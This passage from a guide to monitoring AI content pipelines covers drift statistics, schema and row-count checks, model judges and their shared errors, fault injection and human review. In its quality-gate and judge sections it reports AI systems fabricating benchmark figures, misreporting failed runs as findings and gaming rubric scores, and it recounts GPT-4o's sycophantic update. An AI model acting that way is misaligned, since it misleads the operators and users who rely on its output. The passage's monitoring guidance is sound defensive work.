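Google suggests testing the whole chain with "golden data", which are test inputs with a known correct output. An operator could send the 400-article site's pipeline the verified minutes of a real council meeting each day, leave the resulting article unpublished, and have a script check the date, the names and the vote. This would reveal a broken retrieval step within a day. It would not check the other 400 articles, each of which has its own sources.

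A dashboard's correctness figure may also be less informative than its name suggests. Google Cloud's *Data processing services* recommends tracking correctness and freshness for such systems rather than availability and latency, and it measures correctness by the proportion of items that had processing problems. Software can count only the problems it detects, so it counts a fluent fabrication as a success.

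### Checking inputs against a schema

A schema is a written description of what each piece of data should look like. For the 400-article site's reading times, it might require a number of seconds between 1 and 3,600, or the word "unknown". The site recorded zeros for council news when its analytics requests failed. A check against this schema would reject those zeros before they reached the ranking step.

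*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes schemas that cover each step's output as well as its input. Khurana's system uses language models to plan a data-processing job and write the code for each step. Every step has a contract listing the columns it needs, the columns it must add, keep or remove, the permitted values, and whether the number of rows should rise, fall or stay the same. The planning agent writes a new contract for each task, which saves labour. But if the agent misunderstands the task, the contract will contain the same mistake, and incorrect code may satisfy it.

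A schema catches impossible values but misses plausible wrong ones, such as the near-duplicate client record in one of Pandey's cases, in which every field was valid. How much it catches also depends on how specific its rules are. The error messages behind Wu's false story of a platform crisis were valid text, so a rule requiring text would have accepted them. A rule rejecting lines that begin with "HTTP Error" would have stopped them, but someone would have had to anticipate those messages.

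Counting violations is useful even when each one, such as a single missing field, is harmless. Pandey proposes classifying every response from an outside service as success, partial or failed, and tracking the share that are partial, meaning valid in form but incomplete. If that share rises from 4 to 22 percent, a service is probably failing and a fallback is hiding it. The software needs a list of required fields to recognise a partial response, which is another reason to write the schema.

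### Counting rows between steps

Simple counts can catch errors that leave every individual record looking normal. Khurana's system runs a set of fixed rules after each step, without calling a language model:

| What the rule measures | Warning | Critical alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost in the step | 30% or more | 90% or more |
| Growth in rows | 500% or more | None |
| Rise in the share of missing values | 20 percentage points or more | None |
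| Times the step's code needed revision | 2 or more | 4 or more |
| Running time | 60 seconds or more | 300 seconds or more |
| Cost, as a share of the budget | 80% or more | 100% or more |

Suppose the 400-article site retrieves 2,000 source pages and a faulty filter discards 1,900 of them. A language model that reads the remaining 100 would find no sign of the fault, because those pages are genuine, relevant and well formatted, and none of them refers to the missing ones. A rule that compares the number of pages before and after filtering would detect the loss immediately.

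Faulty joins are hard to see for the same reason. If software matches 400 articles to 400 author records using a field that is blank in both, every article matches every author, and the result has 160,000 rows with sensible column names. Khurana argues that a model examining its own output would not flag such a table. Another argument for separate rules is that a model that misunderstood the task when writing the code is likely to misunderstand it again when judging the result. The rules also run quickly, taking 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task on average.

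The thresholds need adjusting for other pipelines. Khurana tuned them on 30 data-processing tasks in six fields and set the critical level at the point where later steps always went wrong. Many steps in a content pipeline are supposed to discard most of their input. A step that condenses 400 articles into totals for 40 topics loses 90 percent of its rows even when it works correctly. For a step like this, the operator should compare today's loss with the usual loss.

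Total counts also miss small losses that matter. A filter that removes every council story and nothing else might discard 3 percent of the sources, far below the warning level, so the site should also count the sources for each topic.

Passing such checks is weak evidence that a result is right. On a benchmark of 105 scientific data tasks, Khurana's system never crashed when it used the model DeepSeek-3.2, but it solved only 41 percent of the tasks. Some of the unsuccessful runs may have triggered warnings.

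### Measuring drift

A row count reduces a step to one number. To detect a change in the mix of topics, an operator needs a statistic that compares two sets of shares. A common choice is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *q* is a category's share in a reference period, *p* is its share now, and the sum covers all the categories. Whenever *p* is larger than *q*, both factors are positive, and whenever it is smaller, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the total, and PSI is zero only if no share has moved. Suppose a site divided its articles equally among four topics in January and now favours politics:

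| Topic | Share in January (*q*) | Share now (*p*) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 25% | 55% | 0.237 |
| Sport | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Culture | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Business | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.436 |

A PSI below 0.1 is usually read as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as major change. The value of 0.44 is well above 0.25, so it counts as major. These thresholds come from credit scoring, where lenders compare large groups of applicants across a modest number of score bands, and they are not adjusted for the number of articles or topics a publisher has.

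The effect of chance shows why this matters. For small changes, ln(*p*/*q*) is approximately (*p* − *q*)/*q*, so PSI is approximately the sum of (*p* − *q*)²/*q*. If *n* articles come from an unchanged mix, the average value of (*p* − *q*)² is *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. Adding this up over *k* categories gives an expected PSI of about

(*k* − 1)/*n*

With four topics and 400 articles, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.0075, so a value of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a change, even though it counts as negligible under the rule of thumb. With 40 topics and the same 400 articles, chance produces about 0.1, so the rule of thumb would indicate a moderate change on roughly half of all days. An operator can do better by calculating PSI for every day of a past period that people have checked, then setting the alarm above nearly all of those values. Past days are a better guide than the formula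 because real news varies more than random samples do, for example when an election dominates a week's coverage.

PSI is also poor at detecting the loss of a small topic. If council news normally makes up 2.5 percent of articles and then disappears, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so software usually substitutes a small share such as 0.1 percent. The loss then adds only about 0.08 to the total, less than the noise from 40 topics. A separate alert for any regular topic that goes a week without an article would reliably catch the loss.

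### Slow drift and a fixed reference

Comparing each day with the one before can miss a large change if it is slow enough. Suppose the shift towards politics in the table happens evenly over 60 days. The leading topic gains half a percentage point a day, which adds no more than about 0.00014 to the day-to-day PSI. Chance differences between two days of 400 articles add about 0.015, a hundred times as much, so the daily comparison shows nothing unusual throughout.

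A comparison with January's articles shows the drift building up. Ignoring chance variation, PSI passes 0.03 on day 16, 0.1 on day 29 and 0.25 on day 46, so the choice of threshold alone can delay detection by up to 30 days.

A fixed reference has to come from a period when the output was good, and somebody has to confirm that by reading the articles from that period. If Andon Labs had taken its reference from the Gemini radio station's February broadcasts, the template would have counted as normal, and a return to varied speech would have set off the alarm.

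The reference also goes out of date. A site that adds a business section on purpose will exceed its limit every day until somebody approves a new reference. Updating the reference automatically each week would bring back the original problem, because the reference would follow the drift. It is safer to keep both comparisons, using the previous week to detect sudden changes and the approved period to detect slow ones.

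### Measuring variety

Topic shares can stay constant while the writing becomes repetitive. Several statistics measure this, and each has a different weakness.

The easiest measure of output variety to understand is the share of items that contain the most common phrase. Software lists every sequence of, say, four words, counts how many items contain each one, and reports the highest share. The site's name and standard notices will rank highest unless the operator excludes them. This measure catches a spreading catchphrase but misses a template that uses different words each time. Replacing names, numbers and dates with blanks before counting helps it catch some templates.

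Entropy measures how evenly the output spreads across categories:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Dividing the entropy by ln *K*, where *K* is the number of available categories, gives a score from 0, when everything falls into one category, to 1, when the shares are equal. The mix of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent scores 0.84. Unlike PSI, entropy needs no reference, but it can't detect one topic replacing another. If politics and business swapped shares, the score would stay at 0.84.

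The same idea applies to language, where variety can be measured as the proportion of word sequences that are distinct. "The council met on Monday" and "The council met on Tuesday" together contain eight two-word sequences, five of them distinct, so the score is 5/8. Like the vocabulary figures for the radio stations, these scores are comparable only between samples of similar length.

The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Compression replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones, so a higher ratio means more repetition. But gzip searches only the previous 32,000 or so characters, roughly ten short articles. If the 400-article site repeats a paragraph every 20 articles, gzip will miss the repetition, and the operator needs a compressor that searches further back.

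All of these measures treat a paraphrase as new text. Embedding similarity avoids this by using a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A site can average this score over all pairs of articles, but the average may hide a cluster of near copies. A set of 400 articles has 79,800 pairs. If 20 of the articles are near copies of one another, they account for only 190 pairs, or about 0.2 percent. A better check is to find each article's most similar neighbour and count how many are too close. Embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so an article about a song and one about a council meeting may still score as different even if both follow the same template.

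### When an alarm would have fired at the radio station

Andon Labs' published counts for "Stay in the manifest", 80 uses on 10 January and 229 on 14 January, are detailed enough to test the first of these measures. They don't directly give the share of broadcasts affected, so the table assumes 240 or 360 spoken segments a day, with the phrase at most once in each. It also assumes that the phrase aired once on 6 January and that its use grew at a steady rate between the dates with known counts.

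| Alarm when the phrase appears in | 240 segments a day | 360 segments a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of segments | 9 January | 9 January |
| 10% of segments | 9 January | 10 January |
| 20% of segments | 10 January | 10 January |
| 50% of segments | 12 January | 14 January |

The exact threshold hardly matters because the phrase spread so fast. Even the 20 percent alarm would have gone off four days after the phrase first aired and about three weeks before the station's commentary became uniform. The 9 January dates depend on the assumed growth, but the 20 percent result follows from the published 10 January count under either assumption about segments.

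An operator who knew the phrase in advance could have set a much lower limit. A real monitor has to watch thousands of phrases at once, and some of them, such as the name of a hit song, will become common for good reasons.

### Pandey's simulated collapse

A result from Pandey suggests that ordinary metrics are poor at detecting this kind of failure. Over five weeks, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while its diversity score fell from 0.200 to 0.030. Pandey calls this a 6.5-fold reduction, though the rounded scores give 6.7.

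Pandey simulated the system, generating 100 outputs for each week from 20 categories in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. The diversity score is the number of categories divided by 100. The simulation held accuracy at 0.86 to 0.88 by design, so the experiment could not have found that accuracy drops when variety does. Pandey's claim that the diversity score gave two weeks' more warning than accuracy is also hard to interpret, because accuracy never triggered a warning.

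The entropy scores contain a more useful lesson:

| Week | Categories | Diversity | Entropy as Pandey reports it | Entropy relative to 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

By week 4 the system had lost 12 of its 20 categories, but its reported entropy was higher than in week 1. The numbers show that Pandey divided by the logarithm of the number of categories that appeared that week, so the score measured only how evenly the output was spread across the remaining ones. Dividing by the logarithm of 20 every week, as in the last column, makes the collapse obvious. An operator who used the original formula could see a healthy score even after a site had lost most of its topics.

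Pandey also has an interest in the result, because the paper proposes its own monitoring framework, PAEF. Its comparison table lists PAEF as detecting all seven types of failure the paper describes, and no standard metric as detecting more than two. The experiments cover four of the seven, all with synthetic data. Bajaj later cites the flat accuracy and falling diversity as "empirical data", but these results come from the same simulation, so they add no further evidence. Pandey was also the engineer who checked Bajaj's labels.

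The argument doesn't depend on the experiment. Accuracy is an average over individual outputs, so it doesn't change if a hundred accurate outputs are all about the same thing. Pandey's earlier account of a real recommendation system, whose click rate stayed flat while its suggestions became very similar, is better evidence that this happens, though it gives few figures.

### False alarms

False alarms soon become a problem when a site has a monitor for every step, topic and phrase. If a site has 50 independent monitors and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on a given day, at least one will go off on about 39 percent of days. If a real failure starts on one day in 100 and always triggers an alarm, about 39 of every 40 days with alarms will have only false ones.

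People stop responding to alerts when they receive too many. Google reports that the team running Bigtable, one of its internal databases, received so many alerts that it often missed problems affecting users. The team turned off email alerts, temporarily relaxed its performance target, and used the time this freed to repair the underlying faults.

Google's general advice is never to alert anyone just because something "seems a bit weird", except in security work. Operators of content pipelines can't follow this completely, because a silent failure may show up only as a slightly odd statistic. They can match the urgency of an alert to the strength of the evidence. A missing heartbeat or the loss of 90 percent of the rows justifies interrupting someone at night, while a rise in PSI can wait for a daily list that a named person reads. Requiring a statistic to exceed its limit on two days in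 a row also reduces false alarms. If these are independent from day to day, the 50 monitors would then produce one about every 200 days, but alerts about real failures would come a day later.

Google also suggests that teams consider removing alerting rules they use less than once a quarter. This makes sense for a busy web service, but a monitor for rare failures may go a year without an alert because nothing has gone wrong. Operators can test such a monitor by causing the failure deliberately, for example by feeding it a batch of unpublished articles that all contain the same phrase.

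### Falsehoods that don't change

The drift and variety measures all detect change or repetition, so they miss an error that occurs at a constant rate but differs in content each time. Suppose the 400-article site has published one report a day of an invented council meeting since it began, each with a different town and dispute. The reference period contains the same proportion of invented reports as today's output, so PSI stays near zero. The invented reports share no phrases, and their embeddings are as far apart as those of real reports.

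Fabrication can even raise variety scores. Real council meetings have similar agendas and votes, so a model that invents details may produce more varied reports than an accurate one would. Rewarding the pipeline for variety would encourage fabrication. These measures are best used to detect a fall in variety, not to reward output that exceeds the normal level.

### Holdout groups and guardrail metrics

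None of the checks so far shows whether the traffic loop is driving readers away. A fall in returning readers could be due to worse articles, summer holidays or a change at a search engine. To separate these causes, a site needs a long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group of readers who keep getting the older version for months while everyone else gets the optimised one. Holidays and search engines affect both groups alike, so the optimisation probably caused any lasting difference between them.

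The holdout group has to be fairly large. Suppose a site has 100,000 regular readers, and after eight weeks 40 percent of the holdout still visit but only 38 percent of the others do. With 5,000 readers in the holdout, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so a two-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 readers it is about 1.6 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. The site must also count everyone it originally assigned to each group. If it surveyed only the readers who remained, it would miss those the new version had driven away.

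A holdout can easily cover less of the pipeline than intended. If the 400-article site uses an older ranking for the holdout group but shows both groups the same articles, the comparison will measure the effect of the ranking and miss any decline in the writing. A full holdout needs a second pipeline with its old instructions and its own click data, which would roughly double the cost of generation. A radio station with a single broadcast can't run a holdout, because every listener hears the same thing.

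A holdout may take months to produce a result, but guardrail metrics offer some protection in the meantime. These are measures that the operator does not try to improve but won't allow to worsen past a limit, such as the share of readers who return within a week or the number of complaints per thousand views. Suppose a new headline rule raises clicks by 6 percent, and the site allows the share of returning readers to fall by at most one percentage point. A test finds a fall of 0.5 points, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. The site should not adopt the rule yet, since the true fall could be as large as 1.4 points. Many operators would wrongly approve it because the fall was not statistically significant.

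Guardrail metrics are also proxies, so a pipeline that optimised them directly would probably raise them without helping readers. Using them only as limits puts much less optimisation pressure on them. A limit can also apply to unusually good results, as with the ceiling Meta set after version 12 of its chat model scored suspiciously well with the reward model.

The greatest difficulty may be organisational. Pandey notes that the team watching a model's accuracy and the team watching retention may have no common procedure for raising an alarm. One person can watch both in a one-person newsroom, but in a larger company each guardrail needs an owner who can stop a release that has raised clicks, even when the team responsible for clicks objects.

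## Automated quality gates and model judges

Drift statistics and holdout groups describe a site's output as a whole, so they can't stop a particular article. A quality gate can, because every article has to pass it before publication. Most gates check an article's form, so a well-formed but false article can still pass.

### Checks of form and checks of truth

A check of form examines only the article itself. It counts words and headings, loads each link, and searches for unfilled fields, such as the double square brackets in Gannett's soccer report. These checks are reliable and easy to run, but narrow. A link check, for example, can show that a page loads, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

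Checking whether a claim is true means comparing it with something outside the article. If the claim has an exact form, a script can do this without a language model, for example by searching a transcript for a quotation, recalculating a percentage or looking up a meeting in the council's calendar. Paraphrased claims are harder to check because the software has to split the article into separate claims, find the source passage relevant to each one, and ask a model whether the passage supports it.

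*I Let Claude Code Run My Tech Blog*, by the blogger plasmon, describes first-hand five days in which Anthropic's coding agent ran a technology blog. It is an anecdote about one small site, but it records what each check caught. The quality gate required at least 5,000 characters, six headings, a block of code and logical consistency. On the third day, the pipeline wrote an article with benchmark results, including speed and memory use, for a language model called Qwen3-32B. The article passed all four checks, but the blogger stopped it at the final approval step after concluding that no such model existed.

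That conclusion was wrong. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen3-32B*, a page in the research group's catalogue of models. The benchmark figures were still probably invented, because the account doesn't mention the pipeline running the model. The blogger considered adding a gate to check that every model named in an article exists, but this article would have passed it. A better rule would require each measurement to match a log file from an actual test.

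The blogger then added a reviewer, a separate session of the same agent that read each article without seeing how it was written. It caught six arithmetic errors, including a memory figure that was half the correct value. It was much worse at catching false figures that looked plausible. One article gave a model's size as 4.9 gigabytes when the file was 21 gigabytes, and the reviewer caught the error only because it could list the files on the blogger's computer.

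### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that grades another system's output. It usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria such as "every person quoted in the article appears in the source". For each criterion, the judge reads the article and any source material, then returns a verdict and often an explanation.

The judge can score the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly used a separate request for each criterion, because a good impression on one can influence the scores on the others, as it does with human graders. Using separate requests multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost by much less.

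A model judge can grade one article by itself (absolute scoring) or pick the better of two (pairwise scoring). Pairwise scoring suits a choice between two headlines, but it makes a poor gate because both articles may be false. The order of the pair can also affect the result. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that all nine models tested leaned towards the answer labelled A, even though the prompt warned against this. An operator can ask for a verdict in both orders and accept it only if the same item wins twice.

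The operator then sets a threshold and decides what happens to articles that fall below it. Suppose 20 of the hypothetical site's 400 daily articles contain a serious falsehood, and the judge catches 80 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound articles. It flags 16 false articles and 19 sound ones, and lets four false ones through. If the site discards everything flagged, it loses 19 sound articles a day. If it holds them for an editor, the editor has 35 articles to read instead of 400.

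Many pipelines, including the blogger's, instead rewrite a rejected article and submit it again. This weakens the gate if the cause of the error remains. If a meeting has no reliable source, every version of an article about it may be false. If the judge has an independent 20 percent chance of missing each false version, the chance that one gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Allowing only one rewrite before rejecting the article for good would lower that chance to 36 percent.

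A threshold on the total score can also pass work that nobody should publish. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models met 65 percent of the rubric's items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report like this could still earn points for structure and clarity. An article should therefore have to meet critical criteria, such as support for the main claim, whatever its total score.

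Newer models have not removed the need for such conditions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models on Epoch's own work. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. This is only indirect evidence about model judges, because judging work can be easier than doing it. But it is a reason not to trust a model's approval of its own work merely because the model ranks highly on benchmarks.

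### Agreement with human graders

The case for model judges rests partly on a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. Recent results are more mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three inexpensive models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) about 5,000 judgements to make, drawn from nine sets of material that people had already graded. The table covers six of the sets and gives the share of verdicts that matched the human label exactly:

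| Material | Type of verdict | Range for the three judges | Individual human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | Yes or no | 76–79% | Not available |
| Chatbot replies about health | Yes or no | 70–80% | Not available |
| Essays by language learners | Scale | 14–30% | 51% |
| Whole conversations | Scale | 47–57% | 65% |
| Assistant replies | Scale | 39–55% | Not available |
| Long answers to questions | Scale | 65–72% | 55% |

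In the last row, the judges matched the label more often than individual raters matched one another. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68 percent, and no judge's score differed significantly from that. On the assistant replies, giving every item the same grade would have been right 60 percent of the time, more often than any of the three judges.

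The judges tended to give essays lower grades than the human raters did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. This partly explains the judges' very low scores on essays, since a judge that is always one level too strict can match almost no labels and still rank the essays well. Rao and Callison-Burch also used no worked examples or tuning, so an operator who calibrates a judge on human grades may do better. An operator who picks a threshold of 8 out of 10 because it sounds sensible could reject most of what an editor would accept.

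Zheng and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to their own output. It is less clear whether the length bias is as strong in current models, but an operator can easily test for it by using a script to pad 20 articles with repetition and checking whether the judge's scores rise.

A model's preference for its own output is harder to measure, since a strong model's answer may actually be better. A fair test takes questions the model got wrong and compares how often it prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers another model's wrong answer to the same question. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) found that stronger models are better judges overall but lose more accuracy when their own answers are wrong. Altering the text to disguise who wrote it made the judges more accurate, though some alterations didn't help. An operator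 can avoid the problem more directly by using different models to write and to judge, but the two may still make the same mistakes.

### Why extra judges may add little

Suppose three judges each miss 20 percent of false articles, and the site rejects an article if any of them objects. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of false articles. If they always miss the same articles, the three together still miss 20 percent, the same as one judge alone.

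Real judges fall somewhere in between. In the middle row of the table, 10 percent of false articles fool every judge. Each judge misses another 10 percent independently of the others:

| Errors | One judge misses | Three judges all miss | Nine judges all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.8% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Half shared | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

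With 20 false articles a day, three independent judges would let one through about every six days. If half of each judge's errors were shared, about two would get through every day, even with a hundred judges. Extra judges also reject more good articles. If each judge independently rejects 5 percent of good articles, three together reject about 14 percent.

Kohli measured how much real judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli then calculated φ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges, and converted it into a number of effective votes:

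*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges. If φ is 0, the formula gives *k*, and if φ is 1, it gives 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Five judges provided almost 2.0, and no number of judges with this correlation could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The judges all gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and even then they were wrong on 29, or 9.1 percent. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. On two similar sets of 1,000 items, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. An operator can find out which judge is best only by testing them all on material that people have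 labelled.

Using judges from different developers helped little. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers, and a panel with one model from each developer provided the equivalent of only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel still had only about 2.7 effective votes. Kohli tested classification and preference tasks rather than fact-checking, and several of the models are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in newer models. They also tested Jev, a fast classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its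 mistake, compared with about 50 percent if the errors had been independent. The developers' more expensive models also repeated the mistakes.

Live in the Future's *We Built a System That Evaluates Everything Except Whether Anyone Wanted It*, another operator's anecdote, from March 2026, describes a shared blind spot. Five AI critics in the site's pipeline, with different briefs such as legal accuracy, ethics and style, reviewed an article on copyright over six rounds. None questioned the article's assumption that developers were training AI models on the site's own content. The operator then searched the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found no pages from the site. This doesn't rule out that a developer had collected the site's pages, but the article had no evidence that any had.

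The critics improved the article in other ways, and one corrected a misdescribed court case. But their average score rose from 5.9 to 7.8 out of 10 by the fourth round even though the unsupported premise remained. A single search exposed that problem after 30 readings had failed to. If an operator can add only one more check, a new source of evidence is therefore usually better than another model reading the same text.

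### When the judge's score becomes the target

A judge's score can stop tracking quality when a pipeline optimises for it, just as clicks do. Live in the Future also publishes browser games, which its pipeline scored on six criteria and then revised to raise the score. Nine of the 16 games reached 30 out of 30, all by adding a system of player ranks and a feature that used the microphone. An elaborate dungeon game scored the same as one in which the player only rotates a lighthouse beam.

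The site replaced the rubric with one that has ten criteria and reserved the top grade for games that a person has played. The longer rubric may only delay the problem, because the pipeline can learn a new formula that scores well on it. Requiring a human player is more robust because revising a game to raise the judge's score is no longer enough to earn the top grade.

Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that a loop may rewrite its own prompts but must not set the standard for judging its output. The metric and the reference set, a collection of examples with known correct answers, should both come from outside the loop. Otherwise, the loop can raise its score by adopting a standard that doesn't test its weaknesses. For example, if the 400-article site let its writing model choose the test articles, they would probably contain few of the falsehoods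 that the model misclassifies as true.

Dingler tried a small version of such a loop. One model sorted eight customer support tickets by severity and rewrote its own instructions after seeing its mistakes. People had written the severity rules that determined the correct answers. The original instructions got six tickets right. The loop kept a rewritten version that got seven right and rejected a later one that got six. The remaining error was on a ticket at the boundary between two severity levels, which only a clearer rule or more examples could have settled.

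A gain of one ticket out of eight could easily be luck. The flaws in the winning instructions are a more useful result. The instructions included the model's deliberations about how to write them, and one guideline broke off in the middle. The loop didn't catch these flaws because its metric measured only how the tickets were sorted. An outside standard catches only the failures it measures, so the pipeline also needs to check the form of any instructions it writes for itself.

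The 400-article site could build its reference set from articles that an editor has compared with their sources, along with copies in which the editor has planted a false name, vote or quotation. The set has to be fairly large, because a judge that catches 45 of 50 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent. The set would also show how much the judges' errors overlap. If two judges each miss 20 percent of the planted errors, both would miss about 4 percent if their errors were independent, so a joint miss rate of 15 percent would mean that the second judge adds little.

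The operator should keep these articles out of the writing model's context and training data, or the pipeline may learn to pass the test without becoming more accurate. Dingler also recommends rerunning the tests whenever the prompt or the model changes. This is as important for the judge model as for the writing model, because an updated judge may grade more leniently and make the articles suddenly appear to improve.

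### Testing the checks by causing faults

If a quality gate never rejects anything, the pipeline may be very good or the gate may be broken. To tell which, Wu tests each new check by introducing the fault it should catch, confirming that the check raises an alarm, and then removing the fault.

One of these tests failed to trigger an alarm, which led to the discovery that 67 checks had been doing nothing for months. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but these 67 stored it in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran an empty piece of code for each of them, encountered no error and recorded a pass. The 67 checks were roughly one in twelve of the 827 that the system had by the end of the study.

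Deliberate faults exposed other useless checks. Some searched the code for a particular phrase and found it in their own text, so they would have passed whatever the rest of the code contained. Some tests used sample data built on the same wrong assumption as the program they were testing. Wu's operators also staged 16 larger faults, ten to repeat past incidents and six to probe suspected weaknesses. The checks caught all 16 only after the operators had filled gaps found in the first attempt.

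A fact check on a news site can fail in the same way as the 67 empty checks. If the step that splits an article into claims breaks and returns an empty list, the next step will find no false claims and approve the article. The gate should record how many claims it examined and reject the article if it examined none. The operator can also test the gate each day with an unpublished article that contains a wrong vote count, and raise an alarm if the article passes.

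These tests cover only faults that somebody has imagined. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents in his record and asked whether the automated checks in place beforehand could have prevented them:

| Finding | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Earlier checks could have prevented it fully | 0 |
| Earlier checks could have given a partial warning | 2 |
| The checks had missed it because nobody had considered that kind of fault | 12 |
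| Checks added later would block at least half of the same kind of fault | 13 |

Wu concludes that such checks prevent old failures from returning but don't predict new ones. The zero is less striking because the record covers only silent incidents, which leaves out any fault that a check caught immediately. The 13 is a judgement by the people who built the new checks, not a count of later faults that the checks stopped. The 12 is the most informative figure because it means that running the existing checks more often or more strictly would rarely have helped.

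To find faults that no rule anticipated, Wu added a model that critiques the quality of each day's output the next day. This observer found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also had two defects. A wrong assumption about where a file was stored caused a path bug, and the way the software sampled text for the observer led it to report wrongly that a message had been cut short.

The false report of a cut-off message is a small fail-plausible error inside the tool meant to detect such errors. The observer caught both of its own defects, but an observer that reads the wrong file may report no problems every day. Wu therefore tests it with the same deliberate faults as any other component. On a news site, the operator could insert a known fabrication into the material the observer reads each day and check that the observer reports it.

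## What human review catches and how to design it

A person found about 70 percent of the silent failures in Wu's record by reading the system's messages as an ordinary user would. The system's 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of these incidents.

The discoveries began with simple remarks that a digest looked shallow, a message had arrived in two windows, or the previous day's analysis had never come. Anyone with an idea of what the output should be like could notice these things without knowing the code. Wu later made this kind of reading a weekly half-hour session, in which the reader considers how many alerts are unnecessary, how late messages arrive, how much information they contain and how good the replies are. Nobody may write code during the session, which keeps an engineer from spending the whole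 half hour on the first fault.

The 70 percent figure covers only failures that passed the tests, because a fault had to go unnoticed to enter the record. Suppose the tests had stopped 200 other faults during the same eight weeks. If people found 15 of the 22 recorded incidents, they would have found only about 7 percent of all 222 faults. The 70 percent figure is also a rough estimate, and Wu acknowledges that the system may have had an unusually attentive operator.

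Even an attentive reader catches mainly errors that are visible on the page. Anyone listening to the Gemini radio station would have noticed its catchphrase, but for weeks leftover headings passed as Wu's weekly review. A well-written report of an invented council meeting would be harder still to catch, because the reader would have to look up the meeting to find out that it never happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

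Reviewers can also notice a problem without preventing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of a user's saved history and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so training favoured replies like those users had approved. Each change had looked beneficial when the developers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

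The company then ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the combined model generally did well. In an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, the small group who received the new model seemed to like it. Neither result gave much reassurance about flattery, because no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy and people often enjoy being flattered.

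Expert testers also talked to the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these impressions. It later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company recognised the problem in about three days, which is fast compared with most of the failures described so far, but the testers had noticed something wrong before the release began.

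OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when only human impressions pointed to them and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. The account was published a week after the release finished and contains no evidence of how well these measures worked.

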